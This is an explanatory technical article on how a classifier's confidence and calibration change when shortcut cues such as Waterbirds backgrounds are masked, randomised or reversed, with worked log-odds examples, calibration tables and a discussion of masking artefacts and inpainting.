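# Calibration of model confidence when shortcut cues are masked or removed

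## Background: shortcut cues, confidence and calibration

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but may not do so elsewhere. The core feature is the evidence that should determine the label. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, then grass is a shortcut cue for "cow" and the animal is the core feature. A classifier that relies on grass will label most cow photographs correctly but fail on a cow on a beach.

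The obvious test is to remove the cue, for example by hiding the grass, and run the classifier again. The label may well stay the same, but the classifier also outputs a probability, which can change considerably before the label does. The test should therefore measure how far the model's confidence shifts when the cue is removed, and whether the model is still calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

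Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures like the cow-on-grass example under the name shortcut learning. In one of their cases, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

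Their toy example shows why ordinary testing misses shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When location no longer predicted the label, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test images cannot expose this shortcut, because the cue predicts the label in both sets.

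### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the experimenter controls the cue. They took bird photographs that came with species labels and outlines, cut out the birds, and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut cue.

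Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, list their sizes:

| Group | Background matches bird | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | yes | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | no | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | yes | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | no | 56 | 133 | 642 |

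Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, a little over 1%, show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the background doesn't help predict the type of bird. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and exactly half of the test images.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) on this data in the ordinary way, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. The average is high partly because they weighted the groups by their share of the training data, where the two mismatched groups make up only 5%. A network that used only the background would get every image in a mismatched group wrong, so with 60% accuracy this one must also have learned something about birds.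 A network can rely on a cue partially, which is one reason to measure reliance with probabilities as well as with right and wrong answers.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that a model large enough to fit every training image tends towards solutions that require little memorisation. In Waterbirds, it can rely on the background instead of the bird for the 4,555 images where that works and memorise the other 240. In their experiments on synthetic data with separate core and spurious features, error on the worst group levelled off at about 55% for very large models, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. When they replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, increasing model size no longer did any harm. The simulation assumes that the spurious features are less noisy than the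 core features, which they concede may not be true of real data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained blocks of the same network on skewed and on clean versions of Waterbirds and two other image datasets to see where in the network the damage occurs. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and deeper layers mostly by losing core features that would have been useful on clean data. A test that hides the background from a trained model therefore does not restore features of the bird that the model failed to keep.

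### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. With two classes a single logit *z* is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In a two-class task with a single logit, the logit is the log of the odds. A logit of 0 for "waterbird" gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. A logit of −2 gives 0.12, which is the same as 0.88 for "landbird". With more classes, the softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. Confidence is the probability a model gives to the class it predicts, which is the largest of these probabilities. In a two-class task it cannot fall below 0.5.

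For language models, "confidence" has at least two meanings. Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, and is the closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence. Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is, such as "I am 80% sure" or "0.8". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that stated confidence is distinct from accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction in a model's internal activations that tracks whether its answers are accurate is almost at right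 angles to the one that tracks the confidence it states (a cosine similarity below 0.04).

Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect across five open models and four question-answering datasets by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the change in how token confidence compared with verbalised confidence. Anyone who deletes a cue from a prompt should therefore keep the instruction the same, or the token score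 may change for reasons unrelated to the cue.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A model is calibrated when its confidence holds up as a frequency: of all the predictions it makes at 0.8, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

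where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Among the cases where the confidence equals *p*, the share of correct predictions must also equal *p*.

This definition pools the classes. Some work instead fixes one class, say "waterbird", and requires that 80% of the images given a waterbird probability of 0.8 are waterbirds. For a two-class task, the fixed-class version is stricter. Suppose a model makes equally many waterbird and landbird predictions at confidence 0.8, and is right on 90% of the waterbird predictions and 70% of the landbird predictions. The model is calibrated at 0.8 under the pooled definition, because its overall accuracy there is 80%, but not under the fixed-class version. A cue can easily affect two classes by different amounts, so it is worth stating which version is used.

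No finite test set has enough predictions at every exact value of *p*, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. If a bin has 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.85 and 140 of them are right, its accuracy is 0.70. The point falls 0.15 below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident in that bin. A point above the diagonal means the model is right more often than its confidence implies.

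Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of small images. The old network's confidence closely followed its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. However, according to the review of later work in *VOLTA* (2026), newer designs such as Vision Transformers combine high accuracy with good calibration, so large networks are not always overconfident.

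The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A point based on five images looks the same as one based on five thousand, so a histogram of the confidences should appear next to it. The diagram shows calibration across the whole range of confidence, whereas a single score such as the expected calibration error averages the gaps over the bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) included diagrams for all of its models for that reason.

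### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, say a waterbird, gets a higher waterbird score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is what chance would give and 1 is a perfect ranking. Since only the order of the scores counts, squaring every probability leaves the AUROC exactly where it was and can wreck the calibration. (Studies of language models often use AUROC for a different ranking, of right answers above wrong ones.)

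In a hypothetical example, two models classify photographs of 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds. They assign the same labels and get 40 of each type right, but model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80 and model B gives every prediction 0.99. Both models have 80% accuracy, and their AUROC is also the same, at 0.80, because they order the photographs identically. Model A is calibrated, while model B is overconfident by 0.19. If a user sends every prediction below 0.90 to a human reviewer, the reviewer will see all of model A's mistakes and none of model B's.

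*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models that estimate the risk of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Their AUROCs were similar, ranging from 0.81 to 0.84, but one model overestimated the risk for part of the range and another underestimated it.

A model can also be calibrated without being accurate. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a model which always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated. On the Waterbirds training data, such a model would predict "landbird" with confidence 0.77 for every image, regardless of its content, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A model that is well calibrated after the background is removed may therefore recognise birds, or it may be relying only on how common landbirds are.

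### Calibration depends on the data

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so a model can be calibrated only with respect to a particular data distribution. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* reports that a risk model from Heidelberg, where 46% of the men in the training cohort had the disease, overestimated the risk at a British hospital where 29% had it. In Waterbirds, a change in how often the background matches the bird can also cause miscalibration, even though the proportion of each bird type hardly changes. A classifier that used only the background and was perfectly calibrated on the training images would give "waterbird" a probability of 0.85 for every water background, because 1,057 of those 1,241 images show waterbirds. It would give "landbird" a probability of 0.98 for every land background. On the test images, the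 same classifier would be right for 22% of water backgrounds and 78% of land backgrounds. Its average confidence would be 0.92, but its accuracy would be 0.50.

Wald and colleagues use this dependence as a diagnostic. They argue that if patients with a predicted risk of 0.9 fall ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% of the time in another, the model may rely on a feature whose link to the illness differs between the two hospitals.

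Masking a cue creates a new distribution too, so a calibration result from the original images does not carry over to the masked ones. Whether confidence changes when the cue is removed is a separate question from whether it still matches accuracy. A model that relied heavily on the background may lose confidence and accuracy by the same amount and remain calibrated, while another may keep its confidence at 0.95 and get a third of the birds wrong.

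## What should happen to confidence under each test condition

A drop in a classifier's confidence without the background may be an error or a correct response to having less information. To tell which, we can calculate in advance how confident a classifier with perfect knowledge of the training data would be, then compare the real classifier with it. The calculation needs only one core feature and one shortcut cue.

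### Five test conditions

| Condition | Test items | In Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | The cue goes with the label as often as in training | 95% of birds on their usual background |
| Masked | The same items without the cue, core feature intact | The same photographs with the background hidden |
| Randomised | The cue is visible but independent of the label | Each type of bird half on water, half on land |
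| Reversed | The cue is visible and mostly points to the wrong label | Most waterbirds on land, most landbirds on water |
| Cue-only | The cue without the core feature | The backgrounds without the birds |

An item is aligned if its cue points to the right label and conflicting if its cue points to a wrong one. The matched, randomised and reversed conditions differ only in how many aligned and conflicting items they contain. The standard Waterbirds test images form a randomised condition, but the weighted average of 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reported is for the matched condition.

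Ideally, only the cue changes between conditions. *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset in four versions with identical labels, core features and noise. Only the correlation between cue and label differs, at 0.9, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so any difference in a fixed classifier's performance between versions must come from the cue.

Photographs allow less control. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over small photographs from ten classes, using a different texture for each class. They tested classifiers on images with the right texture, another class's texture, no texture, or a strong texture over a heavily blurred object. The blurred version is only roughly a cue-only condition, because a tenth of the mix still came from the object.

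### Adding the log odds

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that a classifier receives two cues: whether the bird looks like a waterbird, and whether the background is water. Each cue indicates the correct label in a known share of the training images. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that waterbirds that look like landbirds are no more likely than other waterbirds to be on land. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of model as a simplified version of a dataset of coloured digits.

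The ideal classifier assigns each label its probability in the training data, given the visible features. Because it has no labels from the test data, it cannot detect that a visible background has stopped being informative, though it can detect that the background is missing.

If the core feature is right with probability *c* and the cue with probability *s*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})} = \pm\log\frac{c}{1-c}\;\pm\;\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

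with a plus sign for a feature that points to "waterbird" and a minus sign for one that points to "landbird". *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a general version for two classes. It subtracts the log odds of the base rate, which both features would otherwise count, and with equally common classes that term is zero.

A feature that is right 90% of the time contributes log 9, or 2.20, to the log-odds. One that is right 80% of the time contributes log 4, or 1.39, and one that is right half the time contributes nothing. When the two features disagree, the one with the larger contribution determines the predicted label.

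"Ideal" here means ideal for the training data, where the cue is informative. The ideal classifier therefore uses the cue, and one that ignored it would estimate probabilities less accurately on matched data.

### Example A: the bird is the stronger evidence

Suppose the bird's appearance is right 90% of the time and the background is right 80% of the time. When they agree, the log odds are 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58, which gives a confidence of 0.973. When they disagree, the log odds are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so the classifier follows the bird with a confidence of 0.692.

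In the matched condition, both features are right for 72% of the images and both are wrong for 2%. They therefore agree on 74% of the images, and the classifier is right on 72/74 of those, or 0.973. The features disagree on the other 26%, where the classifier is right on 18/26, or 0.692. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the classifier is calibrated.

In the randomised condition, the classifier's confidence is still 0.973 where the features agree and 0.692 where they disagree. But the background no longer carries any information, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.90 in both groups. It is therefore overconfident by 0.073 in the first group and underconfident by 0.208 in the second. Each group makes up half the images, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average size of these gaps, is 0.140.

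In the reversed condition, the background is right only 20% of the time. Accuracy is 0.692 on examples where confidence is 0.973, and 0.973 on examples where confidence is 0.692. The table shows the results for all five conditions, including the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy).

| Example A | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
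| Masked | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised | 0.90 | 0.833 | −0.067 | 0.140 |
| Reversed | 0.90 | 0.765 | −0.135 | 0.281 |
| Cue-only | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy stays at 0.90 in the four conditions where the bird is visible, because the bird always determines the predicted label. A classifier that ignored the background would assign the same label to every image, so the two classifiers differ only in their probabilities. The one that ignored the background would have a confidence of 0.90 on every image and an ECE of 0 in all four conditions.

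A stronger cue increases the calibration error that accuracy doesn't reveal. With the bird still right 90% of the time, a background that was right 60% of the time in training gives an ECE of 0.037 in the randomised condition. The ECE rises to 0.080 at 70% and 0.244 just below 90%. Accuracy stays at 0.90 in all three cases and drops only once the background becomes stronger evidence than the bird.

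The signed gap is negative in the randomised and reversed conditions, so this classifier is underconfident on average in both. This may be surprising, since Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* that they would expect a model that relies on shortcuts to be overconfident. In example A, the classifier is overconfident only where bird and background agree, and its larger underconfidence where they disagree outweighs this. A single average over all the predictions would hide the overconfidence.

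The error is easier to see when the images are sorted by background. On water, the classifier gives "waterbird" too high a probability for both kinds of bird. The probability is 0.973 instead of 0.90 for a bird that looks like a waterbird, and 0.308 instead of 0.10 for one that looks like a landbird. On land, it is too low by the same amounts. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found this pattern in a real classifier for collapsed lungs. On balanced test images, that classifier was overconfident for patients with a chest drain and underconfident for those without one.

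Kamath and colleagues analysed a case very close to example A. Their core feature is right 90% of the time, and their cue is right 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other. They compared three predictors, whose outputs convert to these confidences:

| Predictor | Features agree | Features disagree | Loss with the cue reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core feature only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
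| Ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Simplified invariant risk minimisation | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Invariant risk minimisation is a training method meant to make a classifier drop features whose link to the label varies between training sets. In this case, the simplified version depends on the cue more than ordinary training does. All three predictors assign the same labels and so have the same accuracy, but the squared-error loss takes the probabilities into account and shows that the method made things worse.

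Wald and colleagues applied calibration to the same model. Among classifiers that treat the two classes symmetrically, they found that only two are calibrated on both of two training sets in which the cue has different strengths. One ignores the cue, and the other gives every item the same probability. In example A, when bird and background agree, the classifier is right 97.3% of the time if the background is right 80% of the time, but 90% of the time if the background is uninformative, so no single confidence value can match both. This is the main reason calibration can show reliance on the cue that accuracy does not. A classifier's confidence includes an estimate of how reliable the cue is, and that estimate becomes wrong when the cue's reliability changes, even if every label stays the same.

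### What masking alone shows in example A

In example A, hiding the background does not change accuracy, mean confidence or ECE between the matched and masked rows, even though the classifier uses the background on every image.

The individual predictions do change. Without the background, only the bird's contribution of 2.20 remains, and every image gets a confidence of 0.90. Confidence falls by 0.073 where the two features agreed. It rises by 0.208 where they disagreed, because the background had usually been counting against a correct reading of the bird. The falls affect 74% of the images and the rises 26%, so they cancel exactly in the average, and only an image-by-image comparison can detect them. The mean absolute change is 0.108, compared with 0 for a classifier that ignores the background.

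The cancellation happens whenever the label always follows the core feature. In that case, an ideal classifier's mean confidence on matched data cannot change when it loses the cue. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that the only way to leave out a feature consistently with the laws of probability is to average the model's output over the feature's possible values, weighted by how likely they are given the remaining features. For a bird that looks like a waterbird, the background is water 74% of the time, so this average is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.90.

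Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare image pairs by taking the logit of the class predicted for the original image and subtracting the same class's logit on the image without the cue. They point out that removing a cue may leave the predicted label unchanged even when the cue strongly influences the decision. In example A, the difference in log odds is +1.39 where the features agree and −1.39 where they disagree, so the cue's influence is the same size on every image, although the probabilities change by very different amounts. Wang and Lu keep only the pairs with a large enough positive difference, which suits their purpose of tracing evidence for a prediction. A test for reliance should also keep the negative differences, since in example A they account for a quarter of the images and half of the total change in probability.

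### Example B: the background is the stronger evidence

If the background is instead right 90% of the time and the bird's appearance 80%, their log odds swap. Confidence is again 0.973 when the features agree and 0.692 when they disagree, but the classifier's prediction now matches the background when they disagree. In the reversed condition, the background is right only 10% of the time.

| Example B | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
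| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised | 0.50 | 0.833 | +0.333 | 0.333 |
| Reversed | 0.10 | 0.765 | +0.665 | 0.665 |
| Cue-only | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

On matched data, this classifier has the same accuracy, mean confidence and ECE as the one in example A. The two also have the same mean confidence in the randomised and reversed conditions. Without labels, an observer therefore could not tell from mean confidence alone on those data whether a classifier is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

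Masking does separate them. In example B, it changes the predicted label on the 26 of every 100 images where bird and background disagree. The classifier was right on 18 of those 26 before masking and is right on 8 after, so its accuracy falls by ten percentage points. Mean confidence falls by the same amount, and the ECE stays at 0.

The size of the change for individual images depends on which label's probability is measured. The probability of the originally predicted label falls from 0.973 to 0.80 where the features agree and from 0.692 to 0.20 where they disagree, an average fall of 0.256. Mean confidence falls by only 0.10 because, on images where the predicted label changed, confidence is the probability of the new label, which is 0.80.

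Trained networks can match this arithmetic very closely. In one experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the core feature was right 75% of the time, while the cue was right 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in the other. After ordinary training, a small network was only 9.9% accurate on test data where the cue was right 10% of the time, whereas using the core feature alone would have given 75% accuracy.

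### Lost evidence and miscalibration

The masked condition in example B shows that a fall in confidence does not by itself indicate miscalibration. The classifier has lost its best evidence, and a confidence of 0.80 is correct for what remains. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) argues more generally that, because a forecaster may not have had access to all the information, it is often more appropriate to judge calibration relative to a smaller set. A forecast based on the bird alone can be perfectly calibrated but less useful than one based on both features.

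Scores that combine the two aspects can be taken apart. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. As the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains, such scores are the sum of a calibration loss, which comes from probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies, and a refinement loss, which would remain even if they did. For example A, the parts are:

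| Example A | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Masked | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Randomised | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Reversed | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.154 |

Masking and randomising both destroy the information in the background, so the refinement loss rises to 0.090. Of the two, only randomising adds a calibration loss, because the classifier keeps using a background that is no longer informative. In the reversed condition the refinement loss returns to 0.075, because a background that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time. Using that information requires knowing that the background has been reversed.

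Masking should therefore leave an ideal classifier calibrated, however much it relied on the cue. If a real classifier becomes overconfident after masking, its accuracy has fallen more than its confidence. A network like the one in example B might keep its confidence at 0.90 after the background is masked but be right only 80% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.10. It would be failing to allow for missing evidence, which is a separate fault from having relied on the background. If the cue stays visible but stops being informative, even the ideal classifier becomes miscalibrated, and the error grows with how much it relied on the cue.

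### Assumptions that real networks break

Real networks are often miscalibrated even when the cue is intact. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. On ordinary test images, the AUROC on their three tasks ranged from 0.839 to 0.905, yet all three classifiers were miscalibrated to some degree. One subgroup had only four positive test images, too few for a meaningful calibration curve. The baseline for a masked or randomised test should therefore be the same network's ECE on matched data, with enough cases to measure it.

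Even the difference from that baseline can understate the cue's effect. Suppose a network in example A is generally overconfident and multiplies all its log odds by 1.5. Its ECE is then 0.037 in the matched condition and 0.112 in the randomised one, a rise of 0.075 instead of 0.140. The rise is smaller because the network's general overconfidence offsets part of the underconfidence that the cue causes where the features disagree.

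Independence given the label is another strong assumption. Waterbirds comes close to satisfying it if the backgrounds are assigned at random within each bird type, but in natural photographs species tend to appear in their own habitats. When features depend on each other given the label, adding their log odds can give the wrong confidence. In an extreme case, the label is positive when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is present half the time. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, but both together determine it. If one of the features is the cue, a classifier that relied on it completely would have a confidence of 0.5 in the cue-only condition, the same as one that ignored it.

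The ideal classifier also makes full use of the core feature when needed, which a real one may never have learned to do. Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on fixed features from seven sources, including several pretrained image networks. Accuracy on images without the texture averaged 66% when textures had matched the object only at chance level in training, but 36% when they had always matched. The features were the same in both cases, so the less accurate classifiers had information about the object that they had not learned to use. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that training the whole network on skewed data can also make the features themselves worse. A large fall in accuracy under masking therefore reflects the classifier's failure to learn the core feature fully as well as the loss of the shortcut cue.

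The calculation also assumes that the network treats a mask as missing information. But a grey area is itself an input and may shift the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* notes that filling a feature with a fixed value is consistent only with data in which the feature always has that value, and real backgrounds are not always grey.

Finally, each class must be as common in the test data as in training. Otherwise even a classifier that uses no shortcut cue can be miscalibrated, for the same reason as the prostate cancer model at the British hospital. In one of the X-ray collections that Pedersen and colleagues used, a collapsed lung appears in 3.1% of the training images but 10.4% of the test images.

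### From observed pattern to conclusion

All comparisons in this table are with the matched condition. "Same" means the same within sampling error. Per-item changes are changes in the probability of the originally predicted label. For the randomised and reversed conditions, these changes come from showing the same core feature with a different cue.

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Change per item | Permitted conclusion |
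| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked | Same | Same | Same | Close to zero throughout | No sign of reliance, provided the mask hid the whole cue |
| Masked | Same | Same | Same | Some items up, others down | The cue affects confidence but seldom the label, as in example A |
| Masked | Falls | Falls equally | Same | Mostly down, some labels change | The classifier relied on the cue, and its confidence allows for the loss, as in example B |
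| Masked | Falls | Falls less, or not at all | Rises | Varies | The classifier is overconfident without the cue; the loss of evidence or the mask itself may explain the errors |
| Masked | Same | Falls | Usually rises | Mostly down | Confidence depends on the cue or reacts to the mask; a control mask elsewhere in the image can help to separate the two |
| Randomised or reversed | Same | Same | Same | Close to zero throughout | No sign of reliance on the cue |
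| Randomised or reversed | Same | Often falls | Rises | Confidence follows the cue, labels do not | Reliance that accuracy hides, as in example A |
| Randomised or reversed | Falls | Falls less than accuracy | Rises | Labels follow the cue on some items | The cue decides some of the labels, as in example B |
| Cue-only | Above chance | Above chance | Low | Small on many items | The cue alone is enough for many predictions; the low ECE does not count against reliance |

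## Removing the cue without adding a new one

A real image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so it can't leave a missing background out of its prediction as an ideal classifier would. Blacking out the lake behind a duck produces a duck on a black field, which probably never appeared in the training data. If the classifier's confidence then falls, the cause may be the missing lake or the unfamiliar black area.

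### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called the second effect, a shift in predictions caused by the mask itself, missingness bias. They blacked out small square patches in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and tested a ResNet-50 image classifier. It labeled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Some of these labels are reasonable descriptions of the mask, since scattered black squares look like a crossword.

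The network's predictions changed quickly even when the least important regions were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the object in it.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the same problem in brain scans. Their classifier correctly predicted "tumour" on a full scan, and again on a masked scan that kept some of the relevant region. When they masked irrelevant regions instead, it predicted "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks spared the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be. If someone had masked the edge of the scan to test whether the classifier relied on it, for example, the classifier would have seemed to rely on the edge whether or not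 it did.

To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. If $p_k$ is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class *k*, and $q_k$ the share of masked inputs, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans but for only 20% of the masked ones. The divergence is then 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5), or 0.19.

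The divergence can be zero even when masking changes individual predictions. In example B, where the background is the stronger evidence, masking changes the predicted label on 26% of the images, but equally often in each direction, so the divergence is zero. The measure also ignores confidence, because it counts only the predicted class.

Missingness bias can nevertheless affect confidence a great deal, and Sridhar and colleagues list inflated confidence among its effects. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose half the scans show a tumour, and a classifier is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.90, so its log odds are 2.20 in one direction or the other. If a mask moves every scan's log odds by 4 towards "healthy", the scans it already called healthy get a confidence of 0.998, and the others switch to "healthy" with a confidence of 0.86. Mean confidence rises to 0.93,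 although accuracy falls to 0.50.

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that common classifiers for images and tabular data were badly miscalibrated when part of the input was altered. They also argue that calibrating a model on unaltered inputs is not enough to fix this.

### Flat colours, blur and dropped patches

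Black is an arbitrary choice of fill. Jain and colleagues also tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. Blurring the region instead reduced the bias in ResNets but did not remove it. Blurring also leaves some information in the image. Even when they blurred entire photographs, they could still roughly tell what many of them showed, and a blurred lake is still a large blue area. If confidence hardly changes after blurring, the classifier may not rely on the background, or it may still be using the information that remains.

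A flat fill can also reveal the cue through its outline. A black strip that exactly covers a chest drain shows the drain's position and shape. A larger rectangle hides the shape, but it also hides more of the lung.

With a vision transformer, an experimenter can leave out part of an image instead of filling it in. The network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can drop some of them. Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens largely avoided the drift towards unrelated classes. Even when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original object. Blacking out patches also caused less bias in the vision transformer than in the ResNet, though dropping the tokens worked better.

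Dropping tokens to remove a background can also remove part of the object. The outline of a bird cuts across patches, so some patches contain both bird and water. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that contained any part of the region they were removing. On a bird photograph, that rule would trim the edges of the bird, and it might remove most of a small bird.

A stable prediction is not always the right result either, because removing a cue that a network uses should change its predictions. Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still predicted the same other objects. The vision transformer's predictions changed less than the ResNet's, which the researchers count in its favour. But a person may be a genuine cue for tennis rackets or skis, so the two networks may have differed in their reliance on people as well as in their reaction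 to masks.

### Inpainting and recompositing

Inpainting replaces the masked region with content that fits its surroundings, so the result looks more like a training image. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) describes a system that finds tubes and other devices in children's chest X-rays and paints them out. Sometimes parts of the device signal survived or the repair left visible artefacts, particularly when the mask missed part of a thin structure, several devices overlapped in the lung fields, or strong edges near the centre of the chest made it unclear how the texture should continue.

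Its image comparison also shows that a processing step can introduce differences unrelated to the repair. The inpainting network works on images 512 pixels wide, while some originals were about 2,450 pixels wide. Outside the repaired areas, the original and processed images differed by an average of 0.83 grey levels, purely because of the comparison procedure. That is only 0.3% of the grey scale, but it is easy to resize the unedited image in the same way before comparing confidences.

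Recompositing means cutting out the foreground and pasting it onto another background. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), lists several tests of this kind for spurious cues: changing the background, deleting the foreground object, and mixing foregrounds and backgrounds across classes. Recompositing suits Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues built its images the same way. Recompositing ordinary photographs would introduce cut edges and mismatched lighting that are new to the classifier.

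Replacing the background adds a new cue. Moving a duck from a lake to a forest makes it a conflicting item, so a fall in confidence measures the effect of swapping cues rather than removing one. Pasting the same bird onto many backgrounds and averaging the predictions can approximate removal, but the result depends on how the backgrounds are weighted. For a bird that looks like a waterbird in example A, weights that match the training data give the correct waterbird probability of 0.90. Weighting water and land equally gives 0.833, and the 0.067 difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of removal.

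### Editing with a generative model

A generative model can change one feature of an image while redrawing the rest to match. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing image generators into such an editor for chest X-rays. It adds a finding named in a text prompt, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung, but does not erase anything. Editing a normal X-ray gives a pair of images of the same patient with and without the finding. If the finding is a shortcut cue for some other diagnosis, comparing a model's confidence in that diagnosis across the pair shows how much the cue adds.

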